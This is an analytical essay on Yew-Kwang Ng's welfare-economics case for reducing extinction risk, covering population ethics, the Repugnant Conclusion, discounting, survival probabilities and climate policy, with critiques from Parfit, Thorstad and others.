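# Yew-Kwang Ng's Welfare Economics Case for Reducing the Risk of Extinction

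## Ng's idea of welfare and why he counts future people

Yew-Kwang Ng (born 1942) is a Malaysian-Australian economist who works mainly on welfare economics, the study of when one state of society is better than another. He took a commerce degree at Nanyang University in Singapore in 1966 and a PhD at the University of Sydney in 1971. He was a professor at Monash University in Melbourne from 1985 to 2012, then held a chair at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore from 2013 to 2019. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, report that he was drawn to physics, mathematics and philosophy at school but chose economics because he dreamed of establishing communism in an independent Malaysia. He later lost faith in that plan, partly because of the Cultural Revolution and partly because of what he learned as an economist.

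Ng has argued for more than three decades that policy should give great weight to avoiding human extinction. Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, first made the case about decisions such as building nuclear power stations. Ng (2010), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, and Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, carried it over to global warming. Put together, the argument has five premises:

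1. Welfare, meaning net happiness, is what ultimately matters, and one can compare amounts of it between people and add them up.
2. A unit of welfare counts the same whoever enjoys it and whenever they live, and this includes people who will exist only if humanity survives.
3. The one good reason to discount future welfare is that it may never arrive, and the yearly risk of extinction is very low, 0.01% or less.
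4. What people do now can change that risk.
5. A little more consumption adds little to the happiness of people who already live comfortably, whereas extinction would remove the whole welfare of everyone who would have come later.

If all five premises hold, it may be worth giving up a lot of present consumption to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. The first two premises are philosophical, and Ng defended them in papers unrelated to climate or nuclear power.

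### Happiness as the only ultimate good

Ng is a hedonistic utilitarian. He thinks that only happiness is good in itself and that the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness. He told Wiblin and Harris that the word "hedonism" is misleading because most people take it to mean a selfish desire for immediate pleasure. He defines a person's welfare as all their pleasant feelings, spiritual as well as sensual, minus all their unpleasant ones, over the long run.

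Ng (1990) argues in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* that nothing matters morally in a world that never contains a conscious being, or in one whose inhabitants perceive things but feel neither pleasure nor pain. Some readers will think that lying would still be wrong in the second world. In reply, Ng imagines another world where lying does no harm and works much as joking does in ours, so everyone thinks it good. If feeling and all memory of earlier times were removed from both that world and ours, the two would be identical, so lying could not be wrong in one and good in the other. He concludes that if nothing matters without feeling, whatever matters in our world must matter through its effects on feeling.

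That last step doesn't seem to follow, because sentience could be necessary for value without being all there is to it. One might hold, for example, that knowledge or friendship is worth having only for creatures who can feel, but that how it feels is only part of its worth. Ng's judgments about both of his imagined worlds would still be correct on this view.

The more common objection is that people plainly want things other than happiness. Wiblin put it to him with the case of parents who want children even if children never make them happier. Ng answers by asking why a preference departs from happiness, and he finds three causes, which Ng (2003), in *From preference to happiness*, uses to argue that welfare economics is incomplete while it stops at preferences. Ignorance is one, and nobody wants society to maximise a mistake. Another is concern for others. A soldier who could expect a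 fairly happy life volunteers for a mission that will certainly kill him, and he is not confused. But a social sum should still use his welfare and leave out his preference, because the preference would count other people twice. Write person *k*'s preference as

*u*ₖ = *w*ₖ + α × (the sum of everyone else's welfare),

where *w*ₖ is *k*'s own welfare and α, between 0 and 1, is how much *k* cares about others. The social total already contains everyone's *w* in full, so adding *k*'s α-share of it again would be double counting.

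Ng calls the rest irrational. People admit to some of this irrationality, such as staying in front of the television when they know they would be better off getting up. For the kind they don't admit to, Ng points to evolution. Genes spread if they made our ancestors want children, whether or not the children made anyone happy.

Ng's reply about double counting is good. His reply about evolution is weaker than he needs, because natural selection shaped what we enjoy as well as what we want, and it is hard to see why that should discredit only our desires. Calling a desire irrational because it does not serve happiness also assumes the point in dispute, though Ng allows that some would rather say "welfare-irrational". His positive case for happiness as the *only* ultimate good rests only on his having considered the other candidates and found none he could accept.

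Ng notes, though, that his extinction argument only requires readers to agree that welfare is important, even if it is not the only important thing. Someone who also values knowledge or art would lose those in an extinction too.

### Why survival needs cardinal utility

From the 1930s, proponents of a "new" welfare economics tried to make the subject more scientific by giving up comparisons of happiness between people. As a result, many twentieth-century economists could not state the first premise within their own theory. An economist of that school can approve a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody, but has little to say when some gain and others lose. Ng belongs to the older school, which added up individual happiness and used the sum to guide policy. He told Wiblin and Harris he was amused when the Chinese press described him as a representative of the new school.

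Decisions about survival require the older concept of cardinal utility, a scale on which the size of differences has meaning. Suppose a tax would lower everyone's consumption slightly and cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand. To calculate the expected gain in welfare, we need to multiply one in a thousand by how much better survival is than extinction. We can't do this with an ordinal ranking, which records only the order of people's preferences, such as that they would rather be poorer and alive than richer and dead. The scale must also allow comparisons between people, because most of the beneficiaries are not the taxpayers.

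The welfare measure also needs a true zero, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding ten units to everybody's score doesn't change comparisons between states with the same people. But when two populations differ in size, it gives the larger one an advantage of ten units per extra person, even though nobody's life has improved.

Ng uses the smallest change a person can notice as a common unit of welfare. In *An argument for utilitarianism*, Ng and Singer (1990) defend the derivation that this unit counts equally for everyone. It starts from Weak Majority Preference, the principle that one state is socially better than another if at least half the population prefers it and nobody prefers the other. If a change makes half the population better off and the other half worse off, each by an amount just too small to notice, society should be indifferent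 to it. Combining enough of these indifferences shows that one person's barely noticeable gain trades one for one against anybody else's. The economist John Harsanyi had shown in 1955 that, on plausible axioms, social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Ng's derivation adds that the weights are equal.

A critic can ask why a just-noticeable step should contain the same amount of happiness in everyone. People who notice smaller differences in feeling would have more steps between misery and bliss, and so would count for more. The derivation also doesn't cover choices that affect whether people exist at all, as extinction does. Weak Majority Preference depends on what the members of a population prefer, so it applies where the same people exist either way.

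### The proof that Theory X does not exist

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made that question famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He hoped for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would rank populations of different sizes without absurd results. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, list what he asked of it. Among other things, it had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and solve a paradox about adding people to the world. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, proved that no theory can do all of it. The proof uses three ideas:

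- **Mere Addition Principle:** adding people with happy lives, without making anyone else worse off, does not make the world worse.
- **Non-Antiegalitarianism:** if two outcomes contain the same people, and in one of them everyone is equally well off and total welfare is higher, that one is better, other things being equal.
- **Repugnant Conclusion:** for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one, much larger, in which every life is barely worth living.

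The first two look harmless, and together they yield the third. Take three populations:

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | the same 1,000 at 101, plus 1,000,000 people at 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 |
| Equal | the same 1,001,000 people, all at 1.2 | 1,201,200 | 1.2 |

In Mixed, the original thousand people are slightly better off than in Original, and a million others have lives they are glad to have, so Mixed is no worse than Original. Equal has the same people as Mixed, but with higher total welfare and no inequality, so Equal is better than Mixed. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that Equal, with about a million people whose lives are barely worth living, is better than Original, with a thousand people whose lives are excellent. The same argument works for a starting population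 of any size and any level of welfare, because adding enough people at a level just above zero brings the average as close to that level as one likes.

Anyone who rejects the result must give up one of the two principles or transitivity. Ng finds Non-Antiegalitarianism compelling, and it is hard to oppose when stated in words. It is easier to question with numbers, because moving from Mixed to Equal takes 99.8 units from each of a thousand people to give 0.2 to each of a million. The principle therefore implies that enough tiny gains outweigh a huge loss, which many opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion deny.

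### Accepting the conclusion, and a way around it

Ng accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with good lives. He holds the total view, which says that when we compare outcomes impartially, the one with more welfare is better. He attributes the feeling of repugnance to our poor grasp of very large numbers and to a partiality we fail to notice. In his view, we react as if we would lose our own good lives and have to live in the more crowded world.

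But he does not ask people to make that trade. Ng uses α in the formula above to separate ideal morality from self-interest. A perfectly moral person has α = 1 and a perfectly selfish one has α = 0, and he doubts that even saints average 1 over a long period. A person can consistently believe that society ought to maximise total welfare and still behave with an α well below 1. Likewise, existing people as a group may decline to sink to 1.2 for the sake of a million possible people. Where a choice affects only the far future, everyone affected is unborn, so no existing person has an interest to protect and the total view applies in full.

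This position is candid, but it somewhat weakens the case for reducing extinction risk. If present people may favour themselves, the argument shows what would be best but not how much of it they must do. The same question arises when anyone proposes to discount the future.

The 1989 paper also offers a fallback, Theory X′ (read "X prime"), for readers who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion. It maximises number-dampened total utility, which is average welfare multiplied by a function *f*(*n*) that grows more and more slowly as the number of people *n* rises. The theory behaves like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are very many. To rule out the Repugnant Conclusion altogether, *f* must have an upper limit. For illustration, if *f*(*n*) = *n* / (1 + *n*/10,000), which never exceeds 10,000, Original scores about 90,900, Mixed about 10,900 and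 Equal about 11,900. Equal still beats Mixed, but Original beats both. Theory X′ therefore violates the Mere Addition Principle, though by Ng's account only in the less compelling cases.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) point out in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that Theory X′ also implies what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. Under the same function, if we start with the thousand people at 100, adding a million people at 1 lowers the score to about 10,900, while adding ten people in torment at −100 lowers it only to about 89,900. Theory X′ therefore ranks adding the ten people in torment above adding the million whose lives are worth living.

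The ceiling causes a second difficulty. If a constant *K* replaces the 10,000 in the example, adding one more life improves the world only if its welfare is above *n*/(*n* + *K*) of the average. If the future holds a hundred trillion people living twice as well as a happy person today, the theory implies that today's happy person makes the world worse by existing, unless *K* is at least a hundred trillion. But with *K* that large, the theory implies that about 1.01 trillion people at 1 would be better than ten billion at 100. On the total view, just over 1 trillion would be enough. The theory therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in its universal form but still implies most of the cases that bothered people.

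Spears and Budolfson go further in *Repugnant conclusions*, arguing that every candidate ranking of populations implies some instance of a repugnant conclusion if the term is defined broadly enough. If they are right, the conclusion cannot count much against the total view in particular. Ng was one of 29 scholars who signed *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement that a theory of population need not avoid the conclusion to be adequate. The signatories do not all share his reasons. Some accept the conclusion as true, and others are unsure about it.

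### Does the extinction case need the total view?

In his 2010 paper, Ng grants that most economists prefer to maximise average welfare, and claims that the case for preventing catastrophe still holds, though less strongly, on their view. His model adds up welfare year by year, weighting each year by the probability that humanity still exists. One parameter represents the growth of welfare from both better technology and a larger population. Ng says that excluding population growth makes this parameter smaller, but the argument still holds.

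The argument works because the model takes the average "year by year" and then sums over years, so a longer future is automatically worth more. This would not hold for an average over everyone who ever lives. Suppose a hundred billion people have lived so far, at an average welfare of 5, and survival would bring a hundred billion more. If the new people also average 5, the overall average doesn't change, and extinction would be no loss. If they average 4, survival lowers the overall average to 4.5, so extinction would be better. If they average 8, survival raises it to 6.5, but it can never pass 8, however long the future lasts. Ng does expect future people to be much happier than we are, so even this version gives some reason to prefer survival. But it limits how much survival can be worth, so a tiny reduction in risk no longer brings an enormous expected gain. A bounded Theory X′ applied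 to all of history also has a limit, though it could be set very high.

Summing yearly averages is also odd. Ten billion people alive at once count for no more than one billion, while ten years count for ten times as much as one. Parfit distrusted views that treat numbers at one time so differently from numbers over time, and Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that this asymmetry may be absurd. Ng thinks the average view fails anyway, because it ranks ten people at 100 above a billion at 99. A change that benefits everyone can even count as worse. If a hundred million people rise from 100 to 110 while a hundred million newcomers arrive at 80, the average falls to 95.

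Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that such disputes may matter little in practice, because all the main theories might recommend the same climate policy. This seems reasonable for ordinary damage from warming, which falls on people who will exist anyway or on others much like them. But the theories disagree most about extinction, where the loss is largely that future people never exist.

The person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson, whose defence of this view Parfit answered in the 1970s, thought that we want existing people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On this view, never being born harms nobody, so the generations that extinction would prevent are no loss.

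In his 1990 paper, Ng imagines that the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. Everyone accepts, everyone alive is better off, and the human race dies out in about a century. Ng calls this a disaster, and says that a theory which ignores possible people implies that it is an improvement. He calls this result the Extinction Paradox. He also argues that an unborn person is like a person with zero welfare, so creating someone at level *x* is as good as raising an existing person from zero to *x*.

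The zero-welfare comparison will persuade only those who already agree, since a person at zero welfare exists and can gain, while the objector denies that there is anyone to gain in the case of a possible future person. The Devil's bargain is stronger because it removes the violence and early deaths that also make extinction terrible, and most people still balk at it. A determined defender of the objector's view can accept the bargain or say that we balk because we imagine how bleak a childless world would be for those living in it.

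Neutrality also has a logical problem that does not depend on intuitions about extinction. Arrhenius and colleagues ask us to imagine adding to the world either a group of people with poor but positive lives or an equally large group with wonderful ones. If adding happy people is neutral, each enlarged world is exactly as good as the original, so the two are equally good. But the world with the wonderful lives is surely better. A strict person-affecting view also has a problem with climate policy, because large policies change who meets whom and so which children are born. If a reckless policy leads to a poorer future populated by people who would not otherwise have existed, it has made none of them worse off. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem.

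Someone who still holds the strict view must drop the second premise as it applies to survival. Extinction would then be very bad because it might kill everyone alive at the time, but it would be only as bad as those billions of early deaths, and the loss of the long future would not make it worse.

Parfit argued for a milder version in a paper published after his death in 2017. He claimed that an outcome can be good for a person even if the alternative would not have been worse for them. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that, on this "wide" principle, preventing someone's existence does not harm them but does withhold something that would have been good for them. Survival is then better than extinction because it would be good for the people who would live. But the benefit of coming into existence may count for less than an equal benefit to someone who already exists, and Parfit left no rule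 for weighing one against the other.

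## Discounting future welfare, and how much caution extinction calls for

Even if future people count equally, we still have to decide how much weight to give their welfare in today's decisions, because they may never exist. Economists also discount later benefits for other reasons, and at their usual rates, benefits more than a few centuries away count for almost nothing. Ng (2018) calculates in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* that, at 5% a year, an income of $10,000 a year that starts two centuries from now and never ends is worth only $11.56 today. He thinks such rates are reasonable for money but badly wrong for welfare.

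### The Ramsey equation

Economists usually set the discount rate with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the consumption discount rate, the percentage of its value that an extra unit of consumption loses for each year it is delayed. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η = 2 and *g* = 2%, an extra dollar adds about 4% less welfare for each year we wait, because the people who receive it are richer. The yearly discount rate on welfare itself is δ. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, set δ at 0.1%. Its critic William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, preferred 1.5%.

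Ng rejects pure time preference, which means using a positive δ only because the welfare comes later. An impatient person may discount their own future, but Ng thinks a society must treat its present and future members impartially. Most moral philosophers agree, including critics of utilitarianism such as John Rawls.

Ng accepts a positive δ for a different reason. *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization* (Ng 2002) proposes replacing discounting with probability weighting. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk δ of extinction, the probability that it still exists in year *t* is e^(−δ*t*). Multiplying each year's welfare by that probability is equivalent to discounting it at the rate δ. But if we learned for certain that humanity would last another 5,000 years, Ng would give everyone in that period full weight, whereas someone with a pure time preference would still discount them.

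Some economists object that any such weighting creates a dictatorship of the present, because people far enough in the future can never change a decision. Ng replies that people living a trillion to the power of a trillion centuries from now have almost no influence because they will almost certainly not exist.

Parfit thought we should discount for improbability directly rather than use a time discount rate as a stand-in. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) defends the rate as a shortcut, but only for events whose probability and consequences are the same whichever policy we choose. When we compare two carbon taxes, an asteroid strike might qualify, but an extinction risk that the taxes would change does not.

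### Partiality between generations

Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, defends pure time preference without denying that everyone has equal moral status. He notes that he cares more about his wife than about other people, but doesn't think this gives them a lower status. A generation might likewise care more about its children than its grandchildren, and less about each later generation. A positive rate of pure time preference (δ) would roughly track this weakening of kinship over time.

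Parfit had raised two objections to this idea. He held that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm, and that a discount for kinship has to level off eventually, because we owe some concern even to complete strangers. Mogensen rejects both. He argues that ties do seem to matter to harm. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so look stronger if the one is your child. He admits a further difficulty. Each of us has such ties to only some people, so a stranger born in 2300 is not obviously more distant from me than a stranger alive now. He replies that living humanity decides as a whole on a question like climate change, and can have shared reasons to favour the generations closest to it.

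Ng's view is closer to this than it may seem, since he also lets people favour themselves by having an α below 1. But a single α reduces the weight of all future welfare by the same proportion, while a constant yearly rate reduces the weight of distant welfare to almost nothing. Parfit's point about levelling off therefore matters for extinction. Suppose our concern for distant descendants never falls below a hundredth of our concern for one another. A future worth 10,000 years of present welfare from an impartial view would still be worth at least 100 years to us. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, with no such floor, it would be worth 67 years.

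### What a constant risk implies

The mathematics comes from Ng's 1991 paper, *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant at δ, humanity's life expectancy is the average of all possible lifespans, each weighted by its probability:

∫₀^∞ *t* δe^(−δ*t*) d*t* = 1/δ

The half-life is the time *x* that humanity has an even chance of surviving. Setting e^(−δ*x*) equal to ½ gives *x* = ln 2/δ, or about 0.693/δ. At a risk of 0.1% a year, life expectancy is 1,000 years and the half-life about 693. The half-life is shorter because a few very long futures raise the average.

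Now let *W*₀ be the world's total welfare per year today, *P*₀ the probability that humanity exists today (which is 1), and *i* the yearly growth rate of total welfare. Expected welfare is

∫₀^∞ *P*₀e^(−δ*t*) *W*₀e^(*it*) d*t* = *P*₀*W*₀/(δ − *i*), if *i* is less than δ.

If *i* equals or exceeds δ, the sum is infinite. If *i* is just below δ, the sum is finite but much larger than it would be without growth. With δ at 0.01%, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare if there is no growth and 100,000 years if growth is 0.009%.

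The table below assumes no growth and shows humanity's expected loss from a single event with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. The last row uses the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. His estimate covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, and he did not mean it as a constant rate for later centuries.

| Yearly risk δ | Chance of surviving a century | Value of the future, in years of present welfare | Cost of a one-off 0.1% risk |
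|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 10,000 | 10 years |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 1,000 | 1 year |
| about 0.18% (one in six per century) | 83.3% | about 550 | about six and a half months |

Under Ng's figure, a technology with a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity would have to bring benefits equal to ten years of everyone's happiness to justify the risk, compared with about an eighteenth of that under Ord's.

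### Is the risk really below 0.01% a year?

Ng considers even the Stern Review's 0.1% annual extinction risk far too high. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand. He finds this hard to believe of a species that, by his count, has already survived for about half a million years. He also cites the palaeontologist David Raup's estimate that vertebrate species last two to four million years on average. A widespread species that can live almost anywhere should last longer. Ng adds that these lifespans are underestimates for his purpose, because they count evolving into another species as extinction, which is not the kind he is worried about.

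Lifespans of that length imply a yearly risk of 0.00005% or less, at most one two-hundredth of Ng's ceiling. They are good evidence that natural causes are unlikely to drive us extinct soon, but they are no guide to dangers that earlier species never faced. We have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years. The chance of surviving that long would be 99% if δ were 0.01% and 86% if it were 0.18%, so our survival hardly helps us choose between the two.

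A selection effect weakens the historical evidence further, because nobody could observe a history in which humanity had died out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that past success gives no reason to expect future success. Ng thinks this is overstated, and he seems right about natural risks, because we could have observed the extinction of other species.

Ng's argument that the higher rates look absurd is less convincing. A δ of 0.1% means about a 9.5% chance of extinction over the next century, and some people who study the subject think the risk is higher. David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% by 2100.

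Another argument for a high δ is based on the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a vast universe. If life arises easily, our galaxy should have produced many civilisations, and their silence may mean that they tend to destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage of technology. Ng replies that the galaxy is 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light, so few civilisations could have reached us in the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. He adds that some may have visited already, citing unnamed studies of possible ancient visits.

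This reply doesn't work well. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old, so an earlier civilisation could have had hundreds of millions of years to spread, and might have settled here before humans existed. Ng could give a better answer. An essay published by Common Dreams (2021) describes how the writer Holden Karnofsky used a 2018 paper by Oxford researchers to argue that intelligent life is probably extremely rare. If so, the silence is not evidence that civilisations die out early, but we also lose the consolation that somebody else will fill the galaxy if we don't.

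### Why high risk can weaken the case

Thorstad shows that the case for reducing extinction risk often becomes weaker as the risk rises, contrary to what one might expect. In his simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk, and we can reduce only this century's risk. Removing a fraction *f* of that risk is worth *fv*, whatever the level of risk, so even eliminating it entirely is worth only as much as one extra century.

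The figures in the table also show that abolishing this century's risk gains exactly 100 expected years, whether the risk is low or high. At 0.01% a year, this removes only a 1% chance of extinction but protects an expected future of 10,000 years. If the risk is one in six per century, abolishing it removes a much larger chance of extinction, but the expected future is much shorter. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point, is worth less when the assumed risk is higher.

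Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, the multiples are 4.5 and 49,950. Faster growth raises the value of survival, but it also makes the value of reducing risk fall more steeply as the risk rises. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century, rather than in this one alone, is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value when the risk is 20% per century.

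The case does hold if we assume that we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon become very low. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction in each of the next two centuries and a 0.01% risk each year after that. It has a 69% chance of surviving both centuries, and the future is worth about 7,100 years of present welfare, thirteen times as much as if the high risk continued. But the dangerous period must be short. If it lasted fifty centuries, the safe era that followed would add only about one year to the expected value, because we would almost certainly not reach it. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he examines three arguments for such a fall in risk and finds none of them convincing.

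Ng's position on this has changed. In 1991 he considered a survival curve with a dangerous thousand years followed by relative safety, and saw no strong reason to believe in it. He wrote that we may be vulnerable to nuclear war now, but also to something much more destructive later. By 2018 he said that δ can stay small if we behave responsibly over the next century or two, especially once people live on other planets and no disaster on Earth can kill everyone. So if he agrees that the present danger is high, he must also assume that the yearly risk will fall to about 0.01% within a few generations and stay there for thousands of years. If he thinks the risk is already that low, he doesn't need to assume it will fall, but policy has less danger to remove.

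Uncertainty about δ considerably strengthens Ng's case. Suppose we think the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.18% for ever. The expected value of the future is then the average of 10,000 and 550 years, or about 5,300. A constant rate of 0.019% would give the same value, and that rate is far below 0.095%, the average of the two rates. Ng therefore needs the long safe future to be reasonably likely, but not certain. Someone who gives it only a 1% chance would value the future at about 640 years, little more than the 550 years expected at the higher risk.

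### "Very" cautious or "extremely" cautious

Ng defines extreme caution as refusing anything that might reduce humanity's chance of survival, unless the gain is infinite. This would be the right policy if expected future welfare were infinite, because even a billionth of infinity is infinite. If expected welfare is finite, we should be very cautious but can still accept a small enough risk for a large enough benefit.

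An infinite future would also make the partiality that Ng allows irrelevant. A generation that counts future welfare at a thousandth of its own would still face an infinite loss from any risk to the future. It would therefore have to behave as though it were perfectly moral, as would any generation with some concern for the future.

Ng finds no way to avoid this problem. If a generation were willing to accept a 0.1% risk of destroying the future in exchange for a certain improvement in its own life, it would do better to refuse the risk and take a finite amount of welfare from later generations as compensation. Those generations would also be better off, because they would avoid an infinite expected loss. Ng calls it irrational for a generation to put itself first and use future welfare only to break ties, because anyone who cares about the future at all should give up a little present welfare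 for a large enough future gain.

In 1991 infinite expected welfare looked like a real possibility, because world population was growing at more than 1% a year and Ng's preferred δ was a hundredth of that. He argues that such growth has to end. After 20,000 years at 1%, the population would be more than 10⁸⁶ times larger, and there isn't enough matter within 20,000 light years to make that many bodies. Even if settlers travelled at the speed of light, doubling the time would give them only eight times as much matter, and any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes that. Happiness per person has a limit too, because a brain can feel only so much. Genetic engineering might raise this limit a millionfold or even a trillionfold, but further increases would eventually require bigger brains, and so more matter. If welfare can grow no faster than the cube of time, while the probability of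 survival falls exponentially, expected welfare is finite.

The argument needs these limits to hold for certain. Ng admits that nobody knows whether the universe is a closed system that must run down. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the limits are wrong and future welfare is infinite would make its expected value infinite, just as in the original paradox. The argument also needs δ to stay above zero. If the risk fell towards zero fast enough, humanity would have a real chance of lasting for ever, and even constant welfare would add up to infinity.

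Extreme caution would be hard to practice in any case, because refusing a new technology may also reduce our chance of survival if, for example, we later need it to stop an asteroid. A cautious society would have to compare the risks of acting and not acting.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar impasse in 2009 while studying climate change. His dismal theorem concerns the "fat tail" of very bad outcomes, whose probability falls only slowly as they get worse. In standard models, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people approach having nothing. If this value rises faster than the probability falls, the expected benefit of passing one more unit to the future is infinite, and society should apparently give up all its present consumption.

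Ng answers that total expected welfare is finite, so the value of an extra unit of consumption cannot be infinite. That doesn't strictly follow, because if welfare were the square root of consumption, it would be finite at every level of consumption, but the marginal value of consumption would be infinite at zero. His practical conclusion still holds, because if welfare has a minimum and a maximum, no transfer can raise it by more than the difference between them. Ng also points out that a generation that gave up everything would starve, leaving no future generations to benefit.

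### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A finite future can still be so valuable that minute probabilities of losing it outweigh everything else. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to let such probabilities decide our choices. On Ng's basic figures the problem is mild. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is an expected loss of about four days of present welfare, and a one-in-a-trillion risk is a loss of about a third of a second. For eight billion people, a third of a second adds up to roughly one human lifetime. Avoiding that loss would be worth some trouble, but it would not dominate every choice.

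The problem becomes serious with the larger figures Ng sometimes uses. If future people could be a trillion times happier, the one-in-a-trillion risk would mean an expected loss of around 10,000 years of the world's present welfare. Whether we were "very" or "extremely" cautious would then make little practical difference. In his 2018 lecture, Ng also quotes estimates of 500 trillion future lives from Sagan and ten thousand trillion from Bostrom, and suggests that even these may be too low. These estimates fit poorly with a δ of 0.01%. A steady population of eight billion, living 80 years each, has 100 million births a year, so 10,000 expected years would add only about a trillion lives. To reach Sagan's number at that birth rate, δ would have to be about 0.00002%.

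Thorstad makes a related criticism in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. According to a *Summary* of that paper, he objects to calculations that assume a small cut in the total risk over an enormous period, because such a cut requires an astronomical cut in the risk per century. For example, for humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century could be no more than about 1.4 in a million.

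Ignoring any probability below some threshold would avoid fanaticism, but a society that took thousands of risks, each just small enough to ignore, could face a large danger in total. Ng also cannot accept such a threshold, because he holds that maximising expected welfare is the only rational aim under uncertainty. His better defence is not to rely on the trillionfold gains in happiness or the one-in-a-trillion risks. On his basic figures, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is valuable enough without either.

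## Climate policy when mitigation changes the chance of extinction

Ng's main example of a policy that could reduce the risk of extinction is cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The Stern Review called for strong and immediate cuts, and several prominent economists replied that it reached this conclusion only because it used an unusually low discount rate. The choice of rate matters a great deal over long periods. At 1.4% a year, a rate the review used in one of its simulations, a million dollars received 200 years from now is worth about $62,000 today. At 5%, it is worth about $58.

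Ng sides with the critics on the discount rate. The review assumed that η = 1 and that consumption grows at 2% a year, which gives a rate of 2.1%. Ng objects that if η = 1, welfare rises without limit as consumption rises, yet nobody can be infinitely happy. Nordhaus's figures give 5.5%. Weitzman found even η = 3 reasonable, which gives 6% without any discounting of welfare. Ng therefore accepts about 5% for at least the next two centuries. At that rate, even huge economic losses in the distant future hardly count, as Ng shows with his example of the endless $10,000 income worth $11.56 today. He thinks strong and immediate action would be hard to justify if climate change threatened only consumption.

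Ng objects that both sides focused on a less important question, how much consumption we should give up now so that later people can consume more. He thinks we should mainly ask how much to give up so that later people exist at all. Most of the 5% discount rate comes from ηg, which is included because later people will be richer. Their greater wealth is no reason to discount the whole value of their lives, for which only δ is relevant.

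Ng illustrates the choice with two growth rates. If income per person grows at 2% a year, our descendants a century from now will be about 7.2 times as rich as we are. If protecting the climate slows growth to 1.8%, they will be about six times as rich. He doubts they would want the extra 20% of income if it came with a much higher risk of catastrophe and a significant chance of never being born.

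### Marginal and total utility

To decide how much consumption to give up, we need to compare its marginal utility, the happiness that a little more of it adds, with the total utility of being alive. Ng uses happiness surveys to argue that marginal utility is low and total utility is high. In most countries, including many poor ones, people rate their happiness at an average of 7 or more out of 10. Beyond a moderate income, more money seems to add little, because people get used to what they have, and because part of the pleasure of a high income is having more than others, which not everyone can have at once.

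These surveys are weaker evidence than Ng needs. Answers are capped at 10, and he grants that this may explain part of why reported happiness rises so little with income. Unless respondents put the neutral point well below 7, an average of 7 does not show that their lives are well worth living. The finding about income applies to people who are already comfortable, but a fuel tax that makes a poor family cut back on heating takes away consumption with a high marginal utility.

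Still, the case doesn't depend on income having no effect on happiness. Suppose everyone gives up 1% of their consumption for a century, and this makes them 0.1% less happy. Ignoring growth, the total loss is a tenth of a year of present welfare. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, as it is at Ng's δ of 0.01%, the sacrifice is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 100,000. If happiness fell by the full 1%, the threshold would still be only one in 10,000. It is harder to determine whether the sacrifice would reduce the risk by even that much.

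Ng suggests three ways to measure the ratio of total to marginal utility:

- Observe what people pay for safety, such as a higher fare on an airline with a better record.
- Ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death.
- Assume a cardinal utility function and calculate what they should be willing to pay.

Economists usually trust only the first method, which uses actual payments, because people answering a survey can exaggerate without having to pay what they say they would. Ng answers that actual payments are unreliable too. Nobody making them has experienced death, culture and religion affect how people think about it, and evolution has probably made us fear it more than our expected happiness justifies. Data on happiness can help with the third method, but a correlation between income and happiness does not show how much of the happiness the income caused. He recommends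 combining all three. The first two are also limited because they measure what people will pay to prolong their own lives. Someone might pay a lot for a safer flight but very little to ensure that strangers are born in the year 3000.

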